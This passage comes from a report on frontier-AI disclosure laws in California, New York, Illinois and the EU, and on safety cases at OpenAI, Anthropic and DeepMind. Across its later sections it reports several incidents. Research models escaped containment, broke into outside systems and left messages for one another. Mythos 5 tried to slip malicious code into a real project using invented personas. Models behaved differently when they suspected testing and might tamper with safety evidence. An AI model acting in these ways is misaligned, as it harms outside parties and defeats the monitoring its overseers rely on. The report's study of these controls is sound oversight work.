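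Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. They can put these in a system card. The framework is a separate public document in which the company explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before deployment. The company writes its own framework, but the state can fine the company for breaking it.

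The company also decides in the framework how much it can change a model before it owes a new report. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update of GPT-4o to be subtle, so under a law like this it could probably have released the update without a new report.

Like the federal FRONTIER Act, SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in property damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Sycophancy that harmed thousands of people one at a time would not count. Read literally, the law would also exclude an attack in which a criminal directed the model at every step, although fear of such attacks was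 a main reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

The definition lets a developer ignore the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if it is available outside AI models of this general kind. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that rival models could find the same software flaws. That argument alone would not qualify a risk for this exception.

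California has a separate rule for a company's internal use of a model. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Even if the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover, the law didn't require Anthropic to publish anything about it during those weeks.

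### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Among other changes, the law now identifies large developers by their revenue instead of the computing power they use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

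Most of the text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) matches SB 53 word for word, including the required contents of the transparency report. But New York requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York.

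The most important difference between the New York and California laws may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider requiring developers to report or publish more, so New York could ask for better evidence without passing another law. California's law gives no agency such a general power.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the same transparency report and has the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The risk summaries must also be in a machine-readable format, to help outsiders verify developers' claims about their models. This could make models easier to compare, but it wouldn't make a vague summary more informative.

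Only Illinois requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent firm each year to check whether it has followed the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. The senate's version sets out how this works:

- **Independence.** The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor.
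- **Access.** The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer published, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises.
- **Findings.** The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

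An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework, or had left a bad result out of its public summary. This would help because readers of a system card usually cannot tell what it omits. But the auditor checks compliance, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it. Illinois does not require the auditor to assess whether the evidence justified releasing a particular model.

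### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

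Those duties are general, so the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice with a detailed way of meeting them. Developers may sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply. A signatory has to write a Safety and Security Model Report, which must contain much more than a Californian summary:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it, how people are expected to use it, and how its versions differ in their safeguards;
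- estimates of each systemic risk, with the uncertainties and assumptions behind them;
- all test results that bear on those risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the company used none.

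The random samples are a good idea. Without them, a company can choose its most flattering examples, and readers can't tell from a score alone whether a model lacked the ability or the test was badly designed.

The report's "Reasons for proceeding" section is closest to what Eddy wanted. The company must give "a detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. If Anthropic had written such a section before releasing Fable 5, officials could have checked the Amazon researchers' jailbreak against the conditions in it.

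The company sets its own standard of acceptable risk. It must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, include at least one level that the model has not reached, and explain why its method keeps the risk acceptable. The safety margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities and for people who get past the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by restricting access or recalling the model. These rules stop a company from inventing a standard after it sees the results, but two companies could set very different standards and both comply.

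Signatories must give the report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but this extension does not cover the company's reasons for proceeding with the release. That is sensible, since officials need the reasons first. Even so, the office may receive them on the day of release, too late to object before the public has the model.

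A company must update the report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. If it changes a model in a way that materially undermines the justification, it must reassess the risks before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months. The Californian report has no equivalent update requirement, so a developer that learns something alarming about an unchanged model a month after release does not have to revise its report.

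### Lighter treatment for similar models

Repeating every test for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed would waste effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, sets out how a company can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model".

The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about it to make the comparison and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple tests of general and dangerous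 abilities (apart from minor increases that add no material risk), and no known difference in its behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

The company still has to write a model report and justify the comparison, but it does not need outside evaluators for that risk or independent testing after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates. It also does not have to publish a summary of the report for a similar model.

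Doctors reason similarly when they accept trials of one drug as evidence about a close relative. Relying on a similar model is risky because the two may differ in something nobody measured, and the third condition covers only known differences. GPT-4o's April 2025 update did well on tests of ability but was much more sycophantic than OpenAI realised. A company comparing the two versions on ability would have found little to worry about. Admitting older models as references is another weakness, because a company may never have assessed them to the Code's standard.

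The Code limits the harm from a mistaken comparison. When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time if the reference model lost its status because it proved dangerous, although the company still has a separate duty to update its report after a serious incident.

### When access for a few customers counts

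Under all three states' laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. California and New York exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly to research it. None of the laws sets a minimum number of customers or requires that the public have access, so giving access to one customer can count as deployment.

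| Who gets the model | Does a state report fall due? |
|---|---|
| The general public | Yes |
| A single company that uses it for its own business | Yes |
| A government body that tests its safeguards | No, because the purpose is evaluation |
| Academics who study how the model behaves | No in Illinois; probably not elsewhere, if they are evaluating it |
| The developer's own staff | No, but a large developer owes the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment |

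Project Glasswing would therefore count as a deployment if Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, because the partners used the model to look for flaws in their own software. The preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies would also count, unless their primary purpose was to evaluate the model. A developer might want to describe early customers as evaluators. Under the "primary purpose" wording, that would be hard to defend for a bank that uses a model every day to repair its systems, but easier for a company that tries it for a week and sends back comments.

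Under the AI Act, a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. It places the model on the market the first time it does this. Supplying a model to a small group of customers in the EU therefore appears to be enough to count as placing it on the market here too. The Code supports this reading, since it lists limiting access to vetted users among the safeguards a developer may adopt. Limited access can help justify a release, but the company still has to write the report.

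None of these laws requires much evidence about customers. An American transparency report needs to include only "generally applicable" restrictions, which leaves out terms written for one customer. The EU report covers a model's distribution and the differences between its versions, so Anthropic would have to explain why Mythos 5 lacked safeguards that Fable 5 had. It is unclear whether Anthropic would also have to explain why it trusted one security firm and turned down another. A bespoke deployment needs the same report as a broad release, even though the evidence about who receives the model is often the most uncertain.

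### The four laws under Eddy's rule

The laws divide the steps of Eddy's rule between them:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | All relevant results, with methods and samples |
| Justification for each release | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required, with conditions that would undermine it |
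| Who reads it | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

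The American reports are public, so outsiders can look for mistakes, but a company only has to list its results. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to justify releasing a model, which is usually the more important decision.

The states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break this rule by publishing a favorable summary that conceals a damning result. The rule is much less useful against a summary that is accurate but uninformative.

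In the EU, the model report includes the company's reasons for proceeding, but the public may never see them. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can leave out the reasons for proceeding. The AI Office can check the full argument, which is better than having nobody outside the company read it, but the public has to trust both the company and the office.

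None of the four laws requires the balance sheet of benefits and harms that Eddy's method does. Developers have good reason to advertise the benefits anyway, but the omission matters when a company restricts a model, because the people left out may want to know what they lose by it. The omission also makes it hard to judge whether a risk is "acceptable", since people may reasonably accept more risk from a model that helps to repair hospital computers than from one that offers a slightly better chat.

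### The first year in California

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study from November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Governments risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. This dilemma is central to the wider dispute over evidence-based AI policy. California responds by trusting companies to design their own precautions and letting public bodies verify what the companies say.

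The study calls the law "a critical first step" but finds verification underdeveloped. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. It also considers some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The contributors knew the subject well, and some now have a stake in it. Two have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third works for the California office that receives the reports.

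The main releases of 2026 suggest that the largest companies can easily meet the deadline. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos Preview and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it announced them, and OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 when its closed preview began. All of these cards contained much more than a summary. SB 53 can explain only part of this, because both companies were already publishing system cards before it took effect, and the legislature noted that major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law is more likely to make a visible difference at companies that would otherwise publish little, or if a leading developer would prefer to stop publishing.

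The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Such an incident must involve death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's Code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved.

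California's emergency office does not have to start reporting incidents to the legislature until January 2027, and its reports will leave out the companies' names. New York's first report is due a year later, and the Illinois senate's version of the bill sets a deadline of January 2029.

### Europe's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

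It soon used the first of these powers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and a second case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had already found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

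Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the argument that a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. The exemption applies to work on a model before it goes on the market, so a company would have a stronger claim to it if the model was unreleased at the time. If the argument succeeds, the EU could examine a model's public release in detail but do little about a dangerous test the month before. The Code commits its signatories to assess risks throughout development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

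In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin that month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the decision might slip into January. The proceedings would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

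### Whether the reports are a formality

These laws could produce a standard document that lawyers approve and nobody uses. The American laws make this easy because they let a company write its own framework, decide when a modification is substantial, choose its tests and summarise the results. If a company fails to publish, California can fine it up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category and far less for the leading ones. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million.

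The reports published so far are better than this account would lead readers to expect. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 disclosed AISI's partial success against the safeguards and gave reasons to discount the company's own bug bounty. Critics of the decision could use these facts, and a company writing only to satisfy a regulator would probably have left them out. But SB 53 did not require that much detail, so these reports are better evidence of Anthropic's habits than of the law's effect.

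The EU's AI Office read what the companies had disclosed, found it inadequate and asked for more, so its officials were not treating disclosure as a formality. However, the office acted after models had broken into other organisations' systems, so its inquiries don't show that officials can find a weak argument in a model report before anyone is harmed. Even if officials do find one, outsiders may not learn of it, because the reports are confidential.

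The charge is therefore strongest against the states' minimum requirements, which a company can meet with a few paragraphs that nobody could use to dispute a release. The EU's version is harder to reduce to a routine, because a company that has written down what would prove it wrong gives officials something definite to check. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to seek a public version of that account, with anything that would help an attacker redacted. The state's law already requires companies to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

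## OpenAI's safety cases for research, staff use and release

Under the EU's Code, a developer should justify releasing a model. Engineers in other dangerous industries have an established format for such justifications, called a safety case. OpenAI began adopting safety cases in 2026, after its research models had twice reached the internet from systems meant to keep them offline. The company now reviews a model before its staff can use it in ordinary work, and again before releasing it to the public.

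### What a safety case contains

Safety cases spread in Britain after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring each operator to identify the major hazards of its platform and show a regulator that it had controlled them. An operator knows its platform better than an inspector with a general checklist, so Cullen gave it the burden of proof. Britain's nuclear industry already worked in a similar way, and engineers later used safety cases for railways and military aircraft.

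Suppose that an AI company wants its staff to use a new coding model in their ordinary work, where it can read confidential files and connect to the internet. A very short safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States exactly what is safe, for what use and for how long | In six months of staff use, we expect fewer than one unnoticed leak of confidential files |
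| Argument | Connects the claim to the evidence | The model rarely tries to leak files, and a monitoring system catches it when it does |
| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | The model made no attempts in 3,000 test tasks, and the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged leaks |
| Assumptions | List what must be true for the argument to work | Test tasks resemble real work, and real leaks are no harder to spot than staged ones |
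| Remaining doubt | Records what could still be wrong | The model may leak files in a way that nobody thought to test |

The evidence does not support the claim. A model that tried to leak files in one task out of every 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without an attempt, so the tests cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, if staff give the model 260,000 tasks in six months, it could make 260 attempts. The monitor misses 5 per cent of attempts, so 13 leaks would go unnoticed.

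The company could run many more tests, make a weaker claim or change the conditions of use. For example, it could block connections to unapproved addresses. If the block stops 99 leaks in 100, the 13 falls to 0.13 and the claim holds. But this calculation assumes that the block works as well on the leaks that escape the monitor as on the rest. A model that can evade the monitor may also be unusually good at evading the block. The company has to add that assumption to the case, where a reviewer can challenge it. The company would also need a new case before a public release, because this one does not cover users who try to make the model misbehave.

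*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. OpenAI used the first when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and Anthropic used the second when it relied on Fable 5's classifiers. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

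### The escapes that changed OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's stricter approach to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company planned to release, might reach the "Critical" level.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's reports, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never meant to release it. During a security test, the model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left messages for one another on an internal service. A rule that required evidence only before release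 would not have applied to this model.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it so that successful attempts become more likely. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run of such training and began to rewrite its safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work.

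On 20 September another research model got out by using a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. It was working on a training task that involved searching for information. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

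*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but called that "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes a model behave in complex ways that are harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. In late October the company announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

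### What OpenAI has to show at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | What OpenAI tests |
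|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment with no internet during training | Isolation and monitoring | Whether groups of its strongest models can break out |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, and how easily others can monitor it |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | A wider range of dangers, including attacks on the safeguards, with outside testers for the most capable models |

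Both the kind and amount of evidence change between stages. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it mainly needs evidence that the isolation works. The case for staff use depends much more on how the model behaves, because the model can now act on the systems the company uses to build its products. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. To prepare, the company replays records of earlier coding work and checks how the new model would have acted. It also checks whether a model writes its intentions into its reasoning, since a monitor can more easily catch a plan to cheat when it is written out.

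Staff use then provides evidence for the release. OpenAI re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during that use and publishes test results in a system card. During research, a model can be very active even when it has few users. In one project, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and people cannot check every action at that scale.

OpenAI has no separate stage for selected customers. It gives vetted security experts and life scientists access to stronger model abilities through two programmes, Daybreak and Rosalind, and treats the vetting as one of the safeguards for release. This is reasonable if the release review also examines the evidence about the people the programmes admit.

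The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, may check the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. That version already required safeguards during development for a model that reached the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy it.

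The company has also built a central control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. The halt does not depend on the researcher's program, and output also stops if the control system itself fails. In September, however, most of the delay came between the first alarm and the end of the job, and a fast halt is of little use if people take two hours to order it. OpenAI's monitors now avoid that wait by stopping a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

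### The UK test that reached a real software project

AISI, a government testing body, had a similar failure about three weeks before OpenAI published its August changes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts to complete a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' hacking safeguards to measure the most they could do.

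In ten attempts, the models went beyond the task and took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff shut down the tests within an hour.

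The maintainer was not one of the few testers using the model, and had neither agreed to the test nor gained anything from it. AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public products. The July break-in shows the same thing, since Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's research model.

The test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Some of the instructions were faulty and made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI also had not told the model to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some attempts where it had everything it needed. Project Glasswing partners also had a version of Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards, so the result is relevant to those selected customers, although they did not use the model in AISI's set-up.

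AISI said it had allowed internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as abilities improved. A written safety case would have recorded that judgement as an assumption and could have set a date or a level of ability at which someone had to check it again.

### How often other companies ask for evidence

OpenAI ties its evidence to each model and each move between stages, which is broader than its earlier practice. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, but includes internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

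Anthropic mostly reports on risk at set intervals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release. The policy took effect in July and was still current in December. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It must set out the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The last requirement resembles Eddy's balance sheet.

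Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A model that goes only to selected partners doesn't clearly fit either case, although an officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships.

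Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind regularly tests whether its most powerful models are approaching a critical capability level, a threshold at which they could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model externally. In 2025, it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

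| Company | Main occasion for evidence | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | Documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues, which OpenAI proposed in September |
| Anthropic | Every three to six months, for all publicly deployed models together | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
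| Google DeepMind | A model that has reached a critical level is about to launch | Large-scale internal use of some models, and regular tests of ability |

A timetable can catch changes in risk that a rule based on releases would miss, such as when customers find new uses for an old model or a company relaxes a safeguard. But the public may wait months for a full analysis of a model that Anthropic does not consider significantly more capable. A threshold saves work on harmless models but depends on correctly recognising the dangerous ones. GPT-4o's April 2025 update would probably have triggered neither a new Anthropic analysis nor a Google DeepMind safety case, because it changed the model's personality far more than its abilities.

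### Companies that judge their own case

In Britain, an oil company writes the safety case for its platform, and a regulator can reject it. AI companies have adopted safety cases, mostly without giving a regulator that power. OpenAI's leaders decide on its advisory group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and normally tell the board afterwards. These people understand the model well, but a delay costs their company money and may let a rival get ahead.

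Anthropic's policy also lets the company argue that other developers impose similar risks anyway, which is an easy argument to abuse. Before February 2026, the company had committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment because it feared that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That fear is reasonable, but every developer can make the same argument at once. When this argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic therefore requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors.

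Publishing the case only partly helps. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that no outsider can confirm that customers use the same model the inspectors tested, or that a record of the tests is complete. Software makers can address a similar problem by letting anyone rebuild a program from its source and check that the result matches, but a company that keeps its model weights secret cannot simply do the same.

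Safety engineering addresses this by giving someone other than the developer the power to refuse approval. Anthropic's policy says that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only in certain cases, mainly when a report on a model that can automate AI research redacts important information. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. Such auditors would give outsiders more reason to trust a safety case, but a body would need the power to block deployments to play the oil regulator's role.

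### Arguments built to fit a conclusion

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had failed to deal with the danger that probably caused the fire. The engineers had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of service, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

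Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explained more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Eddy's method puts the conclusion last for the same reason. An AI company that has already announced a launch date is in the position he warned about. A well-organised argument can make the company's conclusion more persuasive without making it more accurate.

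Safety engineers have not solved this problem, but they have ways to reduce it. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" so that people would look for dangers, and keeping them short so that others would read them. For each step of an argument, some engineers also list "defeaters", specific reasons the step might fail, and do not accept the step until they have answered them. In the worked example, one defeater is that a model could evade both the monitor and the network block.

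Whoever looks for defeaters should gain something by finding them. AISI had nothing to lose by getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic released the model before AISI finished, which limited how much AISI's work could change the release decision.

### Unreliable evidence, and evidence produced with AI

AI models, unlike oil platforms, may behave differently during an inspection. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people, so a developer cannot learn what a model will do just by asking it.

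Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement would be good evidence for a safety case if it came from better training, but little evidence of how the models act in real use if they had merely noticed that they were being tested.

Developers can also use AI to produce and check the evidence. In its scaling policy, Anthropic warns that models that AI companies use heavily in their own work might have the opportunity to manipulate evidence about the models' safety. Once models can automate research, they might also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether a model has tampered with it.

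Poor work can make a safety case look stronger than it is. If a model writes weak tests, they find few problems, and the system seems safe. The results would look the same whether the model weakened the tests deliberately or did the job badly.

An AI reviewer can also overlook evidence that the developer already has. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The agent found three incidents in which the models had gained access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some records, and the company discovered a fourth incident only while gathering material for outside reviewers. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant.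 The wider search found no further incident of similar severity, which is reassuring if Claude reviews records of Claude models reliably.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, a developer can test it by hiding known problems in a set of records. If the reviewer finds 24 of 40 planted problems, or 60 per cent, and also finds six genuine ones, there are probably about ten genuine problems in total, including four it missed. This estimate is too low if the genuine problems are harder to spot than the planted ones, or if the reviewer recognises the planted ones and examines them more carefully.

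Safety engineers also avoid basing a safety case on one kind of evidence. A developer can combine AI reviews with human inspection, a rival company's model and tests by outsiders, though these help less if they all miss the same problems. When the evidence about a model's behaviour is still weak, the developer can limit what the model can reach, so that the case depends more on locks and network blocks that people can test directly. OpenAI does this during research, but has to rely more on the model's behaviour once employees use it for ordinary work.

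## Whether medicine's distinction fits AI deployment

OpenAI uses the same release review whether a model is going to selected customers or to the general public. In medicine, by contrast, a committee that writes a policy must document its evidence, while a doctor treating one patient can also use judgement. Before an AI company borrows that distinction, it has to work out whether releasing a model is more like writing a policy or treating one patient.

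### Policy or single case

A broad release is a policy by Eddy's definition, because it settles decisions in advance that people would otherwise make one by one. When Anthropic built the classifiers for Fable 5, it decided which hacking-related requests the model would refuse, for every customer, before seeing any of them. A classifier resembles the if-then rules Eddy found in medical textbooks, except that a user cannot choose to depart from it. Anthropic's staff also never meet most users, just as a guideline committee never meets most patients.

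The opposing argument is that each model is a single case. Researchers can give a drug to 500 people and expect the next patient to respond similarly, because the drug stays the same. A developer releases each model once, and the next one may differ in the ways that matter most. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely managed to exploit flaws in Firefox, so Anthropic could learn little from its record about Mythos Preview, which exploited them reliably.

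A run of safe releases can mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions when engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth. On this view, a developer is like a doctor whose patient has an unknown disease. Someone has to rely on judgement because there is little evidence to guide the decision.

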